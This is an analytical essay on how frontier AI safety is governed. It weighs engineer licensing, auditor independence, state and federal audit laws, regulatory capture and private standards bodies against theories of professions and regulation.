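Auditors usually arrive after engineers have made most of the important choices. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, argued that regulation should start with the engineers. She proposed that Congress or the states require a licence to build AI, like the one required to practise medicine. A body of AI engineers would decide who needs a licence, set the educational requirements, write a code of conduct and discipline members who broke it. Courts would judge an engineer accused of malpractice by the profession's standards.

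Sharma thinks a licence would protect engineers as well as control them. If a manager told an engineer to skip a safety test so that a model could be released on Friday, an unlicensed engineer could object but might lose the argument, while a licensed engineer could reply that skipping the test would put the licence at risk and expose the company to a lawsuit. Sharma also expects licensed engineers to find it easier to leave large companies and start their own, whereas licensing companies would favour the incumbents.

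Some critics reply that boards and executives decide what a company builds and when. Sharma compares them to hospital managers, who set budgets but cannot make doctors provide negligent treatment. The comparison fits frontier developers less well because doctors can move to many hospitals, while only a few companies train frontier models. Licensed AI engineers would be in the same weak position as the nineteenth-century engineers whom Larson compared with doctors.

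American software engineers have already failed to establish a licence. Texas began licensing them in 1998. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two main professional societies for computing, opposed licensing as premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The ACM later left a joint project with the other main society, the IEEE Computer Society, to develop software engineering as a profession. The national council that writes engineering exams introduced a software exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

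Low demand probably mattered as much as the dispute over knowledge. Most states let engineers who design products for their employer work without a licence, so a programmer gained little from taking the exam. Licensing AI engineers would require a law closing this exemption, and large employers would have good reason to oppose it.

AI engineers are not licensed, but their professional societies have codes of ethics. The IEEE's code commits members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The ACM's 2018 code asks members to take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. Either society can expel a member for violating its code, but an expelled engineer can still work at OpenAI or Google, because no law or employer requires membership. An engineer who wants to refuse an order can cite a code to show that the objection is more than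 a personal preference.

### Is there enough knowledge to license?

The most serious objection to licensing is that the field has too little settled knowledge to test. Engineers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and developers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities. An exam written today might test candidates on methods that will be obsolete in two years.

Sharma replies that other professions began with crude minimum standards against the worst practices and refined them later. A first code for AI engineers could require a basic knowledge of statistics, documentation of decisions and adversarial testing before release. The history of American medicine supports her point about timing, since doctors held legal monopolies before they had many effective treatments. But those monopolies also protected doctors whose treatments did harm. An early licence can keep out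 reckless engineers, but it can also give official backing to a mistaken method. Limiting the code to practices that few experts dispute would reduce that danger, but it would leave the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, outside the profession's competence.

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), by Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez, is based on interviews with 34 people involved in auditing the ethics of AI systems in seven countries. The audits they described followed roughly the same stages as financial audits, but often had no clear measure of success, no reports to outsiders and little involvement by the people the systems affect. Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explaining a system's decisions. They struggled to interpret regulations and standards because there were few established practices to follow.

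Those interviews suggest that ethics auditors had borrowed their procedure from accountants before agreeing on what counts as passing. The study is limited as evidence about frontier AI because it covered company ethics audits, not tests for dangerous capabilities. Its 34 interviews also cannot establish how common each problem is, and people describing their own work may leave out its worst faults.

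Clear standards would help auditors more than a better exam. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard to audit against. She called California's two laws a small step toward one. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards. Developers' staff will therefore help write the criteria for the organisations that may later assess their employers.

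### Who pays, who grants access and who publishes

Accountants faced the problem of independence long before AI auditors did. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Credentials alone did not protect the public, since Andersen's accountants were qualified and belonged to a profession with a code of ethics and its own disciplinary system.

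The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors but gave the job of hiring them to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. American accountants kept their exclusive right to audit public companies but lost much of their power to regulate themselves. Brundage and his co-authors modeled their "auditor of auditors" on the oversight board, so they want AI auditing to start with the outside supervision that accountants accepted only after a disaster.

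The new state laws adopt part of the lesson. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and California's SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one every year. Only a few companies are large enough to need an audit under the Illinois act, so an auditor that lost one of them might lose a large share of its income. Brundage and his co-authors want standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and urgent work on ways to make auditors' pay depend less on the company they examine.

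The prospect of a job with a developer can influence an auditor as much as fees do. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company right after finishing a favourable report. The law still makes people who worked at the developer on the matters under audit wait 12 months before auditing it.

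The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors fairly strong access rights. It entitles them to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and restrict their notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder for an auditor to prove a disputed finding later. In California, registered auditors must describe any important gaps in their access, but they give that report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

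In Illinois, the developer also controls publication. It has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. A law against misleading statements discourages the developer from hiding a bad result, but the auditor has no duty to disclose it to the public or the state. Under the federal draft, verifiers would report directly to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorney general.

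That draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited. Without this protection, a small firm might refuse the work because it could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar cyberattack. But doctors and accountants can be sued for malpractice, and Sharma expects such claims to make engineers careful. If verifiers cannot be sued, the main penalty for a careless audit will be the loss of a licence, and how well that deters carelessness will depend on whether CAISI has enough staff to notice mistakes.

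## How well the two theories explain the cases

The table compares the seven cases by who held each of the four powers over a standard in early December 2026, and notes where a power begins later.

| Case | Who writes the standard | What makes it binding | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Each company | Nothing, unless a state law applies | Company staff and outsiders the company invites | Nobody, unless a state law applies |
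| European Union | Experts chosen by the AI Office (code); CEN and CENELEC committees (high-risk standards) | The AI Act sets the duties; the code and standards are optional ways to meet them | The AI Office for frontier models; mainly national authorities for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The same authorities, with fines |
| Formal committees | Volunteers whose employers pay them; in China, a state committee under the internet regulator's guidance | A law or contract that cites the standard; in China, the registration rule for chatbots | Certification bodies; in China, assessors and the regulator | Certifiers can withdraw a certificate; China's regulator can block a product |
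| California's SB 53 | Each large developer, on ten subjects the law lists | The statute | Journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Government testing | The NSA with other agencies; Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing, since developers volunteer | Government testers | Neither testing office, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
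| White House accord | Each company, with joint meetings | Nothing | An auditor the company hires and its own directors | Nobody, unless the FTC treats a broken promise as deception |
| Auditors and engineers | Would-be auditors propose criteria, and state agencies will adopt some | Illinois law for audits, from 2028; nothing for engineers | Accreditation bodies, but only for certifiers of management systems | Illinois can fine developers from 2028; California can strike auditors off a register from 2029 |

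Both theories give the leading role to an occupation, so neither fits the table well, since it includes no professional associations. Companies write most of the standards, and governments do most of the enforcement, where there is any. American doctors, by contrast, set their own entry rules through their societies, and legislators then enforced them.

### Closure without a profession

All four signs of closure appear in these cases, though in different groups. Miles Brundage and his co-authors have designed a credential for auditors, but nobody issues it yet. California will reserve some audit work for registered auditors, who don't have to pass a knowledge test to register. Software engineers had an exam, but most of them could work without passing it. The computing societies can expel members, but expulsion doesn't stop them from working.

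The claim that outsiders cannot judge the work comes mostly from companies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. One said that executives who oppose regulation often dismiss experts outside the industry as out of date and hold up "the builders" as the people who understand AI. Doctors' societies made a similar argument to win control for their members, but the executives make it to keep officials away from their companies, and it gives the companies' engineers no authority.

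Developers do exclude others, but through property. Few organisations have the computing power and money to train a frontier model, so no licence law is needed to keep newcomers out. Another interviewee thought that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Developers also control access to unreleased models. By choosing which testing groups may examine a model, a developer decides who can practise, much as a county medical society once did, but it acts on its own behalf and can change its decision at any time. Frank Parkin's broad theory of closure covers this because it counts both property and credentials as means of exclusion, while Larson's professional project does not because it depends on the credential.

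*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives a reason to expect that AI engineers and auditors will struggle to get a licence that keeps others out. A licence raises the price of a service, and buyers will fight it if they are few enough to organise. Stigler therefore predicted that "a small occupation employed by only one industry which has few employers" would have difficulty getting a licence, and this description closely fits frontier AI engineers. In his 1960 figures, an average of about 40 percent of the members of licensed occupations such as medicine and dentistry worked for someone else, compared with 88.5 percent in unlicensed ones such as journalism. For engineers, whom the states only partly licensed, the figure was 96.8 percent.

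Auditors would be self-employed or work for audit firms, but they would have the same difficulty with their customers. Stigler found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, presumably because livestock farmers resisted. Frontier developers are a much smaller group of customers than farmers. Stigler admitted that his statistics were "not robust", and he measured only when a state first regulated an occupation, so his figures support the argument but don't prove it.

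Closure theory is most useful for explaining the auditors, who at least have a draft credential and some legal recognition. It does not explain the developers' frameworks, where companies control the most important judgements and require no qualification. The theory could still fit the auditors poorly if developers in the early 2030s hire accountants, security firms and testing non-profits interchangeably and no common training or exam has appeared, because no group will have restricted who can do the work.

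### Contests over jurisdiction

Abbott's theory does better because it allows for many outcomes short of a monopoly. The rivals in these cases define the danger to suit their own skills, as he would expect. The NSA measures hacking, accountants look at internal controls, and the developers' own testers look for dangerous capabilities.

Claims have also moved between arenas. The claim that developers should name their thresholds and safeguards began as company practice in 2023, became a public promise in Seoul in 2024 and entered California law in 2025. Abbott thought American professions usually won over the public before they won legal protection, but this claim started in the workplace. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a similar movement in the auditing of large online platforms. Under Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act,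 questions that researchers and politicians used to argue over are increasingly decided by law, which recognises certain actors as legitimate auditors.

Several of Abbott's settlements are recognisable:

- America's testing centre has advisory jurisdiction, because it can tell a developer about a flaw but cannot make anyone act on the finding.
- In Europe there is a division of labour. The AI Office sets the criteria for outside evaluators, and the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.
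- Auditors under the Illinois law will be largely subordinate, since they will check whether a developer follows a framework that it wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats this job as separate from judging whether the framework is adequate. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to reviews of compliance.
- Client differentiation separates the certification bodies, which serve any business that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, from small groups such as METR that examine frontier developers.

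The developers' association and the American standards committee fit Abbott's later ideas less neatly. The Frontier Model Forum is an organisation, so it cannot be a hinge, but its support for INCITS 594 could work as one. Developers would get a national standard that starts from their own concepts, and legislators would get a text to cite without writing it. The working group could also become an avatar of the Forum if the Forum's members fill it and bring their doctrine with them. Abbott would then expect it to drift away from them, since ANSI's rules oblige it to answer objections from outsiders. The committee has barely begun, so nobody can yet tell whether either will happen.

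The misfits are serious. Most of the contestants are companies and government agencies, which have no members to train or discipline. Much of the knowledge is also secret, so rivals cannot study and challenge it as they could a subject taught in schools. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named companies' control of information as an important source of influence.

There is also no stable body of abstract knowledge. Abbott divides expert work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Developers can diagnose a model by testing it and treat it with classifiers and monitoring, but they have no agreed method for inference, the step from a test score to the probability of a disaster. For example, there is no accepted theory of what refusal rate would have been enough for Astra. Company leaders use their own judgement instead, which makes it hard for any group of experts to claim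 the task.

*Ecologies of Boundaries* offers a more modest label, "proto-jurisdictions", which it applies to three emerging fields in Denmark, including climate adaptation for water and the prevention of lifestyle diseases. Frontier safety testing arguably belongs in the same category, because several groups have started doing the work before any of them has a recognised claim to it.

Abbott's theory best explains the rivalry between the NSA and the testing centre, where the winner's definition of the problem went into an executive order. It explains the White House accord least well. It can describe the vacancy the accord created for external auditors, but six company leaders and a president agreed the text, and their expert knowledge had little to do with its terms. The Super Intelligence Force's coming report could provide a test of the theory. If officials then gave political staff without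 technical skills lasting control over model evaluation, and the specialists could not win it back, expert knowledge would have counted for much less than Abbott believed.

### Can a company hold a jurisdiction?

Defenders of Abbott can reply that a company may hold a jurisdiction on behalf of the experts it employs. Faulconbridge and colleagues offer some support for this from law and accounting, where the firms themselves shape how professionals respond to new technology. The four largest accounting firms now have well-developed legal services built on their technology, and so have taken their accountants' skills into lawyers' territory. Some firms have also made technologists partners, or put them on the senior management board where the rules forbid partnership, even though the technologists had not taken the usual steps toward becoming a profession.

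Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium*, argue more generally that organisations need professionals' expertise, and professionals need the structures and tools that organisations provide. That is certainly true of frontier AI, where the essential tool is the model.

The reply justifies asking which company controls a task and what settlement it has reached with its rivals. It works less well as an explanation, because accounting firms differ from AI developers in what employees keep when they leave. An accountant who leaves a large firm keeps the licence and can sign accounts elsewhere, whereas a safety researcher who leaves OpenAI loses access to the model, the test results and any say over the release. Any jurisdiction belongs to the company, which can give part of it up for business reasons, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its unconditional promise. If companies count as carriers,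 government agencies must count as well, and the theory then comes close to the claim that powerful organisations compete for important work, which is true but predicts very little.

A real profession would not necessarily prevent company influence either. In the same symposium, Daniel Muzio, a professor at the University of York, traces professional misconduct in scandals such as Enron to boundaries that were too weak, too strong or too uncertain, which led to conflicts of interest and capture by clients. The boundary around frontier auditing is very uncertain, since almost any competent firm may claim the work.

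### Regulatory capture

Stigler's main argument was that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A subsidy attracts competitors who want a share, so an established company would rather have the state keep competitors out. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Politicians agree because a favour is worth a great deal to the industry and costs each voter too little to notice.

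Frontier developers once asked for something like a barrier to entry. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. But the laws that followed do the opposite, putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies and sparing smaller ones. Stigler's original version of capture theory therefore explains little here.

A broader version explains more. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, which includes rules that are too weak. Most of the experts they interviewed in January and February 2024 worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. They named these channels of influence most often:

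| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social and technical status of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The study excluded current employees of frontier AI developers and took place before any of the main rules were in force. Its numbers show which channels experts considered important, but not how much any channel changed a law.

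California's SB 53 matches several of their expectations. A former congressional staffer predicted that large companies would want their existing practices written into law, which would save them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic's support for the bill fits that prediction well. The bill lost its requirement for outside evaluation after the industry lobbied, which is the best evidence of capture in any of the seven cases.

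The evidence can also be read another way. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler did not rule out explanations based on the public interest. He found that states with short rail journeys set stricter weight limits on trucks in the 1930s, and concluded that railways were using the limits to hold back a competitor. But states with short rail journeys may also have been more crowded, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous there. Likewise, SB 53 may resemble the developers' frameworks because developers influenced the legislators, or because those frameworks were the only working examples. The late removal of the evaluators helps more in deciding between these explanations than the general resemblance does.

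Some details also count against capture. CSIS found that Anthropic's proposal for transparency legislation was the only one of nine frameworks without security measures, yet SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. New York requires more detailed safety frameworks than California does (METR, 2026), and Illinois kept its audits.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how far capture has gone. Some of the reported tactics may also have failed.

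Capture theory is weakest at explaining the export controls on Anthropic's models. A government that served the industry is unlikely to have imposed them, though they might have helped some of Anthropic's rivals. Ball adds that other groups could capture an AI regulator, including lawyers, universities and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. So far, none of the seven cases shows this.

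A costly federal law passed over the leading developers' opposition would count against the theory. Observers would need to check lobbying records to identify such a law because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Developers' public requests for regulation could make a law look like a defeat or a victory for them when it was neither.

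### When company practice becomes the meaning of the law

Cofone's argument about AI documentation resembles the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity. In her account, companies respond to a vague law by setting up procedures, which managers and lawyers come to treat as a sign of compliance. Eventually judges do the same, so those the law regulates have given it its meaning, although its text has not changed.

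Her evidence came from American discrimination law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly took the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to defer to these structures when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the case depended on something inside the organisation that a judge could not observe.

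Reviewing Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec picked out three conditions that make this outcome more likely, and SB 53 meets all of them:

- The law is ambiguous, since it asks a developer to describe its "approach" to a subject.
- There is no clear measure of success, because nobody can observe the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented.
- Intermediaries stand between the law and the company. Lawyers already do, and auditors will soon join them.

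California's legislators brought company practice into the law in a single step with SB 53, faster than the judges Edelman studied did. Capture theory better explains what the legislators left out of SB 53, and endogeneity better explains what they included.

Courts have not yet taken the step that Edelman documented, but some people already expect it. Londoño argues that the audits promised in the White House accord will help courts tell a reckless developer from one that had an accident. A judge can easily see that a company had a safety team, an auditor and a board committee, but cannot see whether its model was well aligned. A person who lost money to a fraudster would also have far less power against OpenAI than California's attorney general has.

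Europe is the hardest case for the theory. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and the Commission issued guidelines on what the term means before companies could establish their own practice. The guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its physical infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They are not binding, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that reads the term more narrowly takes a risk.

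An endogenous law can still be useful. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that turning legal duties into management procedures is not always harmful. Written procedures can help outsiders, as the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI showed. They do the most harm when a court accepts them as proof that the company was careful.

California's suit against OpenAI may show how much weight courts will give to developers' own safety procedures. If OpenAI proves that it followed its procedures, but the judge gives them little weight and still finds its conduct unlawful, that would be evidence against Edelman's theory in this field. A dismissal mainly because OpenAI had a framework and a monitoring team would match what Edelman found in employment law.

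### Private rules for a world market

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli start from international rules, where closure and jurisdiction theory are weakest. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011) they argued that governments had handed much of the writing of global rules to private bodies, above all ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission for products and the International Accounting Standards Board for company accounts. Companies compete for influence inside these bodies, and the winners tend to come from countries whose national system fits the international one, with a single body that passes on information early and presents one agreed position. This favoured Europeans over Americans in product standards, because the United States has many competing standards organisations. In accounting it favoured Americans, because one board writes the American rules.

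ISO/IEC 42001 fits best. A private committee wrote it, companies around the world buy certificates for it, and a small country such as Eswatini can build an assessment centre based on it. American work on frontier standards also looks as fragmented as Büthe and Mattli would expect. INCITS, Appia and the planned SAFA have overlapping aims, and NIST is also preparing drafts.

The White House accord shows that frontier AI still has no private body with the standing of those they studied. According to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signatories declared that their four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. ISO can make a similar claim with more authority because governments and companies in many countries already treat it as the place to write such rules.

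The theory does not explain the NSA's benchmark. Büthe and Mattli assumed that governments delegate largely because private experts know more and work faster. American officials had both reasons to delegate, but they kept control of the test and classified it, because the results bear on national security. China's regulator has also kept control of its chatbot standard. Private rule-making may therefore cover management systems, documentation and incident reports, but stop where a government thinks a model could be used as a weapon.

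Appia could test the argument about national systems, because its shorter route to an ISO vote lets American companies avoid the slow work of agreeing on a national position. If countries approved an Appia specification almost unchanged, over the objections of a united group of European standards bodies, a fragmented national system would have proved to be no handicap.
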